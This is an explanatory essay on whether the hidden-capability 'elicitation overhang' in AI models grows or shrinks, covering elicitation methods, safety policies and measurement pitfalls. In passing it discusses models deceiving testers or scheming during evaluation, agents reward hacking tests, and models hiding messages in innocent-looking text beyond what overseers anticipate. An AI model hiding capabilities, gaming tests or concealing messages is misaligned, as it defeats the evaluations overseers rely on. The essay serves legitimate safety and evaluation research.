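# Whether the Elicitation Overhang in AI Models Is Growing or Shrinking

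## Elicitation and the overhang it leaves

An AI language model can often do more than its users and testers have got it to do. Elicitation means getting a model to show abilities it already has, through better instructions, better software around it, more computation or a little extra training. The elicitation overhang is whatever ability stays hidden after that. Researchers disagree about whether the overhang grows or shrinks as models improve. The disagreement matters because developers and governments decide how to handle a model largely by testing what it can do.

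### How developers make a model

Developers make a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text, and the training program adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to improve the predictions. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language, facts and programming, but it only continues text. If a user types in a question, it may produce a list of similar questions, because exam papers on the web look like that.

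Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. RL is easiest when a computer can do the scoring, for example by checking a sum or running a program's tests. Business plans and laboratory advice can't be checked this way, and several arguments about the overhang depend on that difference.

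Post-training is partly elicitation. A base model might write working code only when the prompt is formatted in a particular way, but after post-training it writes code on request. Nobody can draw an exact line between eliciting an ability and teaching a new one. The usual convention is to count light training on a modest set of examples as elicitation, since so little training is unlikely to have taught the skill from scratch, and to count a long RL run as part of making the model.

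### Four ways of getting more from it

Prompting, the least resource-intensive elicitation method, changes only the model's input. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is the standard example of a model with an ability discovered after release. It usually failed multi-step arithmetic word problems when asked for the answer directly. Users, and later researchers, found that it solved markedly more of them when the prompt had it write out its working first, a technique now called chain-of-thought prompting. The weights had not changed, so the model already had this ability at release, although the tests OpenAI published with it had not shown it.

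A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop to act in. A model repairing a program can only guess at the fix without a scaffold, but with one it can run the program, read the error message and try again.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a task. A model can use more of it to reason for longer, or to make several separate attempts from which a checker picks the best, a method researchers call best-of-N. Testers usually cap it with a token budget, the most tokens a model may read and write on one attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes scaling up inference compute as widespread across multiple developers, so a tester who sets a small budget may be testing a model with much less compute than customers use.

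Light training, or fine-tuning, changes the weights slightly. It requires more access, either to the weights themselves or to a developer willing to run the training.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the compute would have. These figures compare one way of using a model with another. They don't show how much further a better method could raise performance, or whether the gains are growing or shrinking from one generation of models to the next.

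The same limit applies to every measurement of this kind, so two quantities need separate names. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of tasks with a plain prompt and 55% inside a good scaffold. The measured gap is 15 percentage points. The elicitation overhang is the difference between what the model has been shown to do and what it could do under the best elicitation within a stated budget. Here it is the difference between 55% and a figure that nobody knows, perhaps 58% or perhaps 90%, so researchers have to infer it.

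The budget belongs in the definition because people differ widely in the resources they can put into elicitation. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses elicitation experiments partly to model this, since malicious actors vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. The same model can have one overhang for a lone amateur typing questions into a chat window and another for an organised group running many copies of it.

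AISI also calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and says its methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. To address this, its staff follow a checklist. Before an experiment, they set a baseline for comparison, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They guard against leakage, where test material gets into the data used to tune the method. They look for egregious failures, such as a model misusing a tool, and fix them before drawing conclusions about ability. They also work through the prompting techniques that might help, and write up negative results so that colleagues do not repeat failed approaches. These steps should make results easier to compare, but testers still have no rule for when to stop, because a failed attempt at elicitation looks the same whether the model lacks the ability or the method was poor. *When does capability elicitation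 bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, addresses this problem and concludes that how well elicitation works is "a messy empirical question".

### The dispute of 2025

In 2025, Gabriel Alfour addressed the direction of the overhang in a post titled "We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad" on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduces him as a co-founder of the AI safety start-up Conjecture. Alfour argues that companies race to train the next model when they could be studying the current one, and that the resulting overhang is large and consistently underestimated.

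One commenter's best guess was that the overhang had held steady or shrunk since GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, because RL had already brought out much of the capability that was easy to elicit. Another suggested it might grow because existing elicitation methods would probably fail on sufficiently advanced systems, perhaps gradually. This commenter called the argument novel and did not strongly endorse it.

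These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Alfour's claim is mainly about the overhang's size and the first commenter's about its direction. An overhang can be large and still be shrinking. The commenter complained that they couldn't tell which of the two the post was arguing. Alfour replied that the overhang had grown on some axes, since money and research go overwhelmingly into scaling, and had shrunk on others, as people made the easiest improvements first. The commenter acknowledged that models may well be under-elicited on messy real-world tasks whose results are hard to check.

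A third participant doubted that current models had any substantial overhang and asked for an example of a useful task that a current model fails but could do with better elicitation. Alfour answered that people now know far more about using models than they did three years earlier, and that the same will be true in another three years, whether or not anyone can name an example today. This is a reasonable argument for some overhang, since that is what happened with GPT-3. But it doesn't establish how large the overhang is, and a sceptic could accept all of it and still expect each round of discoveries to be smaller than the last. Someone else in the thread asked more precisely whether the best models of six, twelve or eighteen months ago could perform at today's level with maximum elicitation. An experiment could test this, but nobody in the exchange had run one, and all the views on the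 trend were judgements from experience and general reasoning.

### Why the direction matters

Alfour concluded that if an overhang exists, a model may be well past a danger line by the time a test shows it getting there. His worry applies to many safety policies, in which a developer names a dangerous ability, tests for it, and adds safeguards when the result crosses a threshold. Because tests can miss some of what a model can do, a careful developer acts somewhat before the threshold.

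METR (2024), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, included in its example evaluation protocol a margin for abilities that later enhancements might unlock. These enhancements might come from the developer before the next round of tests, or from malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly ones with stolen weights. To estimate roughly how big the margin should be, METR ran preliminary experiments on how much modest additional elicitation effort could improve agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

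An example with invented numbers shows how much underestimation the margin can cover. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. In this example, a policy is meant to put strong safeguards in place before any model reaches a time horizon of ten hours. Its designers allow for tests that underestimate the time horizon by a factor of 2.5, so the safeguards take effect once a model tests at 10 / 2.5 = 4 hours.

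- Let the true underestimate be 2-fold. A model that tests at 3.9 hours can really manage 7.8, and the policy is right to leave it alone. When a successor tests at 4 hours its real horizon is 8, and the safeguards arrive with two hours to spare.
- Let the underestimate rise to 3-fold. The model that tests at 3.9 hours can now manage 11.7. It is past the limit, and the policy does nothing. Every model that tests between about 3.3 and 4 hours falls into the same hole.

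The margin holds as long as the ratio of true to tested ability stays at or below the factor the designers chose. The test scores in the two cases are identical, so the developer could not detect the change from its records. The direction of the overhang therefore matters separately from its size. Designers can allow for a large but stable underestimate by choosing a large factor once. If the underestimate is rising, a factor that was more than enough for last year's models can be too small for this year's. A falling overhang is also a problem, because at a 1.2-fold underestimate the same policy would require safeguards on a model with a real horizon of 4.8 hours, less than half the limit.

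Such a factor has been hard to establish in practice. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, that version defined capability levels, attached safeguards to each, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. It also mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer". In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer and that current techniques could not confidently predict one, so staff had relied on empirical observation and rough forecasts. The review also found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting, even though chain-of-thought was well known by then and Anthropic was one of the most safety-conscious developers. Anthropic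 judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low, but it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, keeps capability thresholds but relies on argument. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, either by using the developer's products or by stealing its model weights. Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it cannot promise unconditionally to follow it alone. It also says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a threshold has been passed. A developer that bases such a case on low test scores has to show that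 it tried hard to raise them, and the case about stolen weights has to account for elicitation by outsiders.

European rules are more direct about elicitation. An appendix to the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers it, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the requirements. Companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during testing. The methods must also match what potential misusers could manage and how the developer expects customers to use the model. Examples include adapting inference compute, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. The Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers' published practice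 with this standard. It found measures such as cyber tests with flexible token limits and weapons-related tests that counted the model as successful if any of five attempts succeeded.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the underlying law, the EU AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, with powers that include ordering a recall. The "state of the art" standard has the merit of moving as methods improve, but it refers to the best methods known on the day of the test, and the overhang consists of what those methods miss.

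If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can partly repair a mistake of this kind by adding filters, restricting access or withdrawing the model when someone discovers a new ability in it. Developers can't do this with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, because nobody can recall the copies. The margin for these models has to cover every elicitation method that people will invent while the copies remain in use. The commenter who thought the overhang had probably not grown since GPT-4 still considered it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation effort could get much more help with biological weapons out of existing models, which would make the open-weight ones more dangerous than they seem.

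## What it means for the overhang to grow or shrink

Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the overhang is growing, because they may be subtracting different things. As a formula for one model on one task, with a stated budget and a rule about which elicitation methods are permitted, the earlier definition is

overhang = best achievable performance − demonstrated performance

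Best achievable performance includes what could be achieved with methods nobody has invented yet, while demonstrated performance is the highest score anyone has obtained from the model. Both have to assume the same budget and level of skill. If a laboratory has reached 70% by spending a million dollars, and the question is what an amateur could do with a hundred dollars, subtracting the laboratory's 70% from the amateur's best possible score could give a negative number.

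The size of the overhang can depend heavily on the budget and the permitted methods. Suppose that an amateur who can only write prompts has got a model to solve 40% of a set of programming tasks and could get it to solve at most 45%. An organised group that can also fine-tune the model has got it to 55% and could get it to at most 85%. The overhang is 5 points for the amateur and 30 points for the group, on the same model and tasks.

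The budget also has to cover both finding a method and using it. Chain-of-thought prompting took people a while to discover, but it uses only some extra tokens per question. Picking the best of a hundred attempts is an obvious idea that takes a hundred times as much computation on every task. The measured overhang also depends on whether the budget is set in tokens or in money. If the price of computing halves, a fixed sum of money buys twice as many tokens, so the best achievable performance can rise even though the model has not changed.

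The choice of task matters at least as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents inside the company had success rates of 79% at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. The overhang therefore can't exceed 21 percentage points on monitoring, but it could be as high as 75 on writing that code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report by MIT Technology Review that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff considered none of the results useful. Here the overhang is even less certain, because the models may be unable to do this, or nobody may have found out how to get them to. The overhang could shrink on programming while growing on research planning, and someone who tested only programming would miss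 the growth.

### One model over time, and successive models at release

If a model's weights, the task, the token budget and the permitted methods are all fixed, the model's best achievable performance is constant. Its demonstrated performance can only rise as people find better methods within those limits, so the overhang can shrink but not grow.

This sounds wrong at first, because a discovery like chain-of-thought prompting seems to make the overhang bigger. What it makes bigger is the measured gap. GPT-3's users learned that the overhang had been larger than anyone had known, and by learning it they used some of it up. The quantities add up as follows:

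overhang at release = gains found since release + overhang that remains

If a model has an overhang of 50 points at release and people find 15 of them in the first year, 35 remain. If they have found 30 in total after three years, 20 remain. An observer sees only the gains, which rise from 0 to 15 to 30, and may wrongly conclude that the overhang is growing.

A model's overhang can grow even when the model stays the same, if the limits on elicitation loosen. Cheaper computing loosens them when the budget is set in money, because the same budget buys more computing. Stealing a model's weights also loosens them, because the thieves can fine-tune a model that they could previously only prompt.

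The other trend is the change in release-day overhang from one model to the next. This trend matters most for the safety margins in Anthropic's and METR's policies, because developers have to choose safeguards for a new model before the world has spent years experimenting with it. The two trends can run in opposite directions, since every model's overhang could shrink after release while each new model starts with a larger one than the last.

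People often use arguments about the overhang in old models to support claims about new models, and vice versa. Alfour argues that people keep getting better at using models, which is a good reason to think the overhang in old models has shrunk. The implication for new models is ambiguous, because developers apply what they have learned to each release, which raises its demonstrated performance, but the new model may also have abilities that the old methods don't elicit.

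### How the unit can reverse the answer

Even after settling the model, task, budget and methods, researchers must choose a unit for measuring the overhang. Suppose better elicitation raises an older model's score on a set of tasks from 20% to 50%, and a newer model's from 65% to 90%.

| Unit | Older model | Newer model | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30 | 25 | Shrinks |
| Ratio of success rates | 2.5 | 1.38 | Shrinks |
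| Log-odds | 1.39 | 1.58 | Grows |
| Share of failures removed | 37.5% | 71.4% | Grows |

The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The older model's odds rise fourfold, from 20/80 = 0.25 to 50/50 = 1, so its log-odds rise by ln 4 = 1.39. The newer model's odds rise 4.85-fold, from 65/35 = 1.86 to 90/10 = 9, so its log-odds rise by ln 4.85 = 1.58.

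A gap measured in percentage points tends to shrink as models improve because scores cannot exceed 100%. The newer model started at 65%, so it could gain at most 35 points no matter how much ability its initial score missed, while the older one started at 20% and could gain 80. Log-odds have no upper limit, and they count a move from 90% to 99% as a large improvement.

The same reversal appears in real data. OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The shorter tasks improved slightly more in percentage points (23 against 22), but the longer tasks improved more in log-odds (1.28 against 1.05). These figures measure general progress over seven months rather than differences between elicitation methods, but the arithmetic is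 the same.

None of these units is the true one. A test score puts models in order, and that order stays the same under any change of unit that keeps higher scores higher, but the relative size of two gaps may not. Which gap is larger can depend on the unit unless one gap lies entirely inside the other. For example, if elicitation takes the older model from 20% to 50% and the newer one from 30% to 45%, the newer model's gap is smaller in any unit that treats both models' scores alike. Successive models rarely fit this pattern, because the newer one usually starts higher and ends higher.

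Which measure makes sense depends on how it will be used. Percentage points suit a user who gives a model a hundred separate chores, because they measure how many more get done. The remaining failures matter much more to a user who needs ten steps in a row to succeed. If the steps are independent and each has the success rates above, the overhang has grown enormously for this user, because better elicitation raises the chance of completing all ten from almost zero to 0.1% for the older model and from 1.3% to 35% for the newer one.

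Time horizons have the same problem. Suppose better elicitation doubles the horizon of an older model from one hour to two, and doubles the horizon of a newer one from eight hours to sixteen. As a ratio the gap is constant. In hours it has grown from one to eight. It is also possible to express the gap as months of progress, by asking how long the field would normally take to improve that much:

gap in months = doubling time in months × log₂(ratio)

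*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced the time horizon, found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, put the current pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. An overhang that stays twofold has therefore shrunk from about seven months of progress to about four, even though the effect of elicitation on the horizon hasn't changed.

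This could mislead a developer with a safety margin. Suppose the underestimate in its tests rises from twofold to threefold while the doubling time falls from seven months to four. The gap in months then drops from 7 to 4 × log₂(3) ≈ 6.3, but a policy that allows for a 2.5-fold underestimate, like the hypothetical one in the previous section, no longer covers it. Ratios are the better unit for margins that multiply or divide a horizon, while months are better for estimating how soon ordinary progress would deliver the same ability anyway.

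### Why nobody can put an upper limit on the overhang

A better elicitation method gives a lower bound on the earlier overhang. If a new scaffold raises a model's score from 55% to 65%, the overhang before that discovery was at least 10 points. This holds only if the successes are genuine, which is why METR looks for reward hacking, where an agent passes by exploiting the way the test works instead of doing the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that software flags suspicious runs and several people then review them.

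Failed methods don't set an upper bound on the overhang, because best achievable performance is the maximum over every permitted method, and nobody can list all of those, let alone try them. When performance is scored as a percentage, a model at 55% can't have an overhang above 45 percentage points, but that limit comes from the scale and isn't evidence about the model. Overhangs measured in time horizons have no such limit.

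METR's procedure shows roughly how much effort goes into a typical published figure. Its staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures using a small development set of tasks. They then launch six independent runs on each task in a larger test set, with limits on tokens and time. This usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It reports that on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The model clearly has the ability to do the tasks with mixed results, and a way of picking out its good attempts would raise its score. Six failures in one set-up aren't enough to tell whether it lacks the ability to do the tasks it failed every time.

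The AI governance researcher Aaron Scher considers the claim that today's best models could automate 95% of current AI research tasks if a strong team worked on them for four years with a tenth of the compute used in pretraining. He thinks most people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI believe this is false, including those who expect AI to transform the world within a few years, but he sees no way to show that it is false. Testing it would require working on a single model with many different methods for a long time, and the field moves on to the next model too quickly for that. Besides extra inference compute, the methods would have to include scaffolds, prompts, fine-tuning, direct intervention on a model's internal activity, and new versions of all of these. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, reached the public only in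 late 2024, and Scher suspects that comparable discoveries remain. He thinks it is plausible that current models could do almost all of today's AI research after a few years and thousands of independent attempts at elicitation, with no new pretraining.

One commenter replied that the claim is too vague to judge, because it might already be true under some definitions of automating 95% of research tasks. If it means nearly complete automation, the commenter said, people could get a fairly good idea of whether it holds by extrapolating trends and putting in some effort, and they already have some indirect evidence.

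Scher and his critic can both be right, because Scher is asking for a demonstration and his critic is offering an estimate. Such an estimate might come from extrapolating a trend. Suppose three successive doublings of the effort spent on a model added 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. If each further doubling adds half as much as the one before, all of them together will add only another 2.5 points, so it would be reasonable to conclude that not much is left. But a new kind of method could break the pattern. Someone who spent the summer of 2020 rewording prompts that asked GPT-3 for a direct answer might have seen a similar flattening curve, and would have missed chain-of-thought prompting. Extrapolation therefore reduces uncertainty about known families of methods much more than about unknown ones. How much it reduces the total uncertainty depends on how often people expect to discover a new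 family, which is a matter of judgement.

Scher also allows a large compute budget, a tenth of what was used for pretraining. That would be enough for a long RL run, which by the usual convention counts as making a new model. Part of what he describes is therefore outside the elicitation overhang, although it would matter just as much to a government that wanted to pause AI development by banning new pretraining.

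### Why newer models can seem better elicited than they are

Researchers can measure only the gains found so far, and people have had longer to find gains in older models, which makes the overhang in those models look larger. Suppose every model has an overhang of 30 points at release, and people find 10 of those points in each of the next three years. At the start of 2026, the measured gaps for models released at the start of 2023, 2024 and 2025 would be 30, 20 and 10 points. A chart of these gaps by release date would slope downwards even though the overhang at release had not changed.

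Comparing models at the same age, for example by counting only the gains that people found within a year of each release, corrects for differences in time but not in effort. In the invented case, this gives 10 points for all three. Scher suggests that BERT may have been the last thoroughly elicited language model. Google released it in 2018, and thousands of researchers spent years adapting it to different tasks. If each newer model gets less attention before its replacement arrives, a comparison at the same age still understates the newer models' gaps.

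A cleaner experiment would apply the same methods, with the same effort, to an old model and a new one and compare the gains. This experiment is also biased, because engineers design current scaffolds for current models. An old model may gain little from scaffolds that don't suit it, which would make the new model's gap look larger by comparison.

Some of the decline on such a chart could also be real. Developers now train models to write out their reasoning, so users get the benefit without having to ask for it, and it counts toward the model's demonstrated performance. To tell a real decline from hindsight bias, researchers would need to know how much capability remains hidden in new models, which is what they are trying to measure.

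The tests can also hide gaps in newer models. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the time a skilled human needs for each task in its suite to the model's chance of success. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Locating it requires both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails, and the suite has few tasks that the strongest models usually fail. In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the larger suite was also nearly saturated.

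The resulting uncertainty is large. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, a difference of about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

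If a better scaffold doubled every model's horizon, METR's suite would clearly show the improvement for an older model at one hour. A newer model at 12 hours would reach 24, well past the point where METR trusts its own figures. Comparing the two scaffolds on the same tasks cancels some of the error, but it can't make up for the suite's missing longer tasks. Anyone who takes the lack of a reliable difference to mean that the scaffold didn't help will wrongly conclude that the newer model has less left to elicit.

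METR has since built a newer set of tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented results from it on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take humans far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by the technology news site The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about a working week. If that is accurate, the ceiling has risen from 16 hours to about 40 or more. Old and new horizons may not be comparable on one chart of the overhang, however, because models' estimated horizons changed when METR revised its suite in January, which METR attributed mainly to the different tasks and to random noise. A study of the trend would have to run both older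 and newer models on the same tasks, with both weaker and stronger elicitation.

### Gaps that resemble the overhang

If one tester has shown that a model can reconcile a company's accounts, the ability counts as demonstrated, and the elicitation overhang for that task stays the same however many firms use it. Slow adoption leaves a different gap, between what AI can do and what companies use it for, which people sometimes also call an "overhang". *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter article from May 2026, argues that a new record for autonomous work will not by itself persuade American companies to hand tasks over.

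Adoption can also change quickly while abilities stay the same. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. This shows that researchers find the agents useful, but not that the agents became 62% more capable or that anyone uncovered a hidden ability. However, people who use a model heavily are more likely to stumble on better ways of using it.

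The overhang is the gap between two levels of performance on the same task, so it differs from the gap between a model's performance in tests and at work, which involve different kinds of task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the tasks AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google are much shorter than METR's chart and the forecasts based on it suggest, and that the difference is widening. Better elicitation might close some of this difference, for example by giving an agent the background knowledge that an employee has. The rest may be a real inability to do messy work, which better elicitation would not fix.

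New training is harder to classify, because it can raise a score either by bringing out an existing ability or by creating a new one. Suppose a base model solves 20% of a set of tasks, a long RL run raises that to 70%, and a good scaffold then raises it to 80%. If the RL run counts as elicitation, the base model had an overhang of at least 60 points, but if the run counts as making a new model, that new model had an overhang of at least 10. Researchers still disagree about how far RL creates abilities, so anyone studying the trend has to pick one convention and apply it to every generation. If they treat RL as elicitation for older models but as part of the model for newer ones, they will find a shrinking overhang whether or not it is shrinking.

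The most similarly worded term is the "publication elicitation gap", which *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) defines as the difference between the AI systems a published paper tested and the systems a reasonable reader today would take it to be about. For example, a medical journal might publish a paper in 2026 that tests GPT-4o mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024, and concludes that "AI" cannot diagnose some disease. A reader will naturally apply this conclusion to the much stronger models available by then.

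Gringras and Salahshoor searched a database of academic papers and found 18,574 that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning or a smaller group of other fields. They scored the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150 on this index. They then compared the highest-scoring model in each paper with the best one publicly available when the paper's researchers ran their tests. They could do this for 12,668 papers, and the median gap was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between tested and available models was growing by 4.07 points a year.

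The median gap depends heavily on test dates, which most papers don't state, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. In the 746 papers that do state the date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. If the estimated dates are too late, they would inflate the gap by comparing a model with rivals that didn't exist when it was tested. Researchers who record their dates may also be more careful and choose stronger models. In either case, 3.52 is probably the safer figure for careful papers, and 10.45 is a rough figure for the literature as a whole.

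The ECI gap is a difference between two models, while the elicitation overhang concerns only one, so neither number measures the overhang. The ECI gap could be 10 points even if every model were perfectly elicited, and its growth may show only that academics are falling further behind the companies.

Gringras and Salahshoor also discuss a problem much closer to the overhang, which they call configuration underspecification. Papers leave out whether a model had tools, a scaffold or extra time to reason. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models disclose whether the reasoning mode was on. To illustrate how losses from poor settings might compound, they calculate that nine settings that each preserve 90% of a model's performance would together leave 39% of it, if the losses were independent. Another example, based partly on published coding scores, leaves about 12%, but they warn that four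 of its factors also include a change of model. The scaffold factor, for instance, compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the apparent loss from a poor scaffold comes from the difference between the two models. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the evaluations with better settings, which would be necessary to find out how much the tested models could have done.

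## The argument that elicitation methods fail on more capable models

The commenter who suggested in the 2025 exchange over Alfour's post that the overhang might be growing expected today's elicitation methods to fail eventually. If most measurements of AI change smoothly, these methods should become less effective gradually, and the decline may already have started. Set out in full, the argument is:

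1. Current elicitation methods would fail on sufficiently advanced models.
2. The failure is more likely to set in gradually than all at once.
3. It need not wait for models to deceive their testers, and need not look like deception when it comes.
4. Methods do not improve fast enough to compensate.
5. Therefore the overhang grows as models improve.

The commenter never stated the fourth premise, but the conclusion depends on it, because people who test advanced models will have newer methods than today's. The commenter did not hold the argument strongly and aimed it mainly at safety cases, which are developers' structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. The commenter thought that many safety cases treat under-elicitation as either harmless or caused by a scheming model, and assume that scheming is all or nothing and that testers would notice it.

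### Bounding people and bounding the model

Whether an elicitation method has failed depends on its purpose, and Redwood Research distinguishes two. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could get out of a model by prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolding it. Generalisation-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a model might do when something in real use triggers behaviour that the tests did not.

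A developer bounds what people could do with a model by comparing their labour and skill with those of its test team. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists it represents and is probably more skilled. No team can represent the entire machine-learning research community, which will keep inventing methods, but a developer whose weights are secure can repeat the tests as new methods appear.

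A more capable model does not change this comparison much. If no human teacher or grader can bring out an ability, attackers probably can't either, at least until someone finds a new method. The argument that elicitation methods fail is a bigger problem for generalisation, where the tester has to predict what a model would do in conditions that the test doesn't reproduce, and the model may show the ability without any human bringing it out.

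### Where human teaching runs out

Redwood's analysis gives several reasons why elicitation might fail even if the model doesn't cleverly resist it. Most come from the limits of the people doing the training.

In fine-tuning on human demonstrations, people write out good performances of a task, and training adjusts the model's weights until its output resembles theirs. Training penalizes any difference from the human answer, even when the model's answer is better. A model that could have found a ten-line proof therefore learns to write the forty-line proof in the examples. Demonstrations can raise a model to roughly the level of the demonstrators, but they don't train it to exceed that level.

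Human grading gets around this, since people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. It stops working when they can no longer tell which answer is better. Suppose that a grader compares two answers and picks the better one with probability p. Training on the grader's choice moves the model towards the better answer with probability p and towards the worse one with probability 1 − p, so the average push in the right direction is proportional to

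p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

At 95% accuracy this is 0.9, at 60% it is 0.2, and at 50% it is zero. Below 50%, which is possible if wrong answers are more persuasive than right ones, training makes the model worse. More graders help only if their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of 101 independent graders who are each right 60% of the time is right about 98% of the time. If they all accept the same plausible errors, the vote is no more accurate than a single grader.

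Redwood points out that people can delay this problem by concentrating their effort. A human can spend a week writing or checking an action that an agent produces in five minutes, so grading may break down only when models are far beyond human level. But a model that is worse than people overall can still be better at a particular task. Redwood's example is a model that recognises the owner of an anonymous Twitter account from the style and content of the posts, which a tester in a hurry probably couldn't do.

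The best strategy for a model may also be one that no human would demonstrate. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has compared agents with human experts, the agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as the humans. Frequent scoring suits a system that works quickly and makes many small attempts, so an agent that learned by copying the experts would check its score less often and might do worse. RL can discover such strategies by trial and error, but there are sometimes too many possibilities to search. For instance, there are many ways to hide a message in innocent-looking text, and people may not guess which of them a particular model is good at.

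The remaining difficulty is a shortage of examples. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and demonstrating a month-long project takes a month. Redwood also considers a future model that learns while it works by updating an internal state. Such a model might generalise from shorter periods and keep learning for a month, but existing training algorithms are known to work poorly over very long sequences. Its developers would then have no way to train it to show the ability.

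However, elicitation sometimes needs very few examples. A handful of training examples can remove a model's habit of refusing requests, because "do not refuse" is a simple rule. Redwood expects the same to hold for other simple habits that lower performance. A shortage of examples matters most when a model must learn something complicated before it can show what it can do.

These limits all apply most strongly to tasks that only people can judge. If a computer can check a proof, RL will reward the ten-line version whether or not any mathematician would have thought of it. The premise that current methods will fail is therefore much more convincing for business strategy or research planning than for programming and mathematics.

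### Elicitation without human labels

Some researchers are trying to elicit models' capabilities without human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, which fine-tunes a base model on labels that the model generated itself. The algorithm looks for a set of true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On small training sets, it matched fine-tuning on correct labels. In a summary of the paper, the researchers warn that training on human judgements might produce models that tell people what they want to hear even when it is wrong.

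That result came from tasks with known answers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked whether such methods would still work under conditions closer to those in which people would need them. They used two base models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and had them judge whether statements were true without writing out any reasoning. They tested unsupervised methods, which use unlabelled examples of the hard task, and easy-to-hard methods, which use labelled examples of a much easier task in the hope that what the model learns will carry over. The easier task here was deciding which of two numbers is larger.

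Several of these methods use a probe, a simple formula that reads a model's internal activity instead of its answer. For each claim, the researchers gave the model two versions of a prompt, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and recorded the internal activity at the last token. A probe looks for a consistent difference in activity between the two versions. Ideally, that difference reflects whether the claim is true, but it could reflect any prominent feature of the text.

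Canavan and colleagues therefore gave the models a competing feature. Each item was a school-level mathematics problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and they added a remark that a professor favoured an answer matching one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the researchers altered one solution's punctuation, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they altered its tense, most stayed within 2. They attribute the difference to the professor's opinion being more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense, which makes the methods more likely to pick it up in place of truth.

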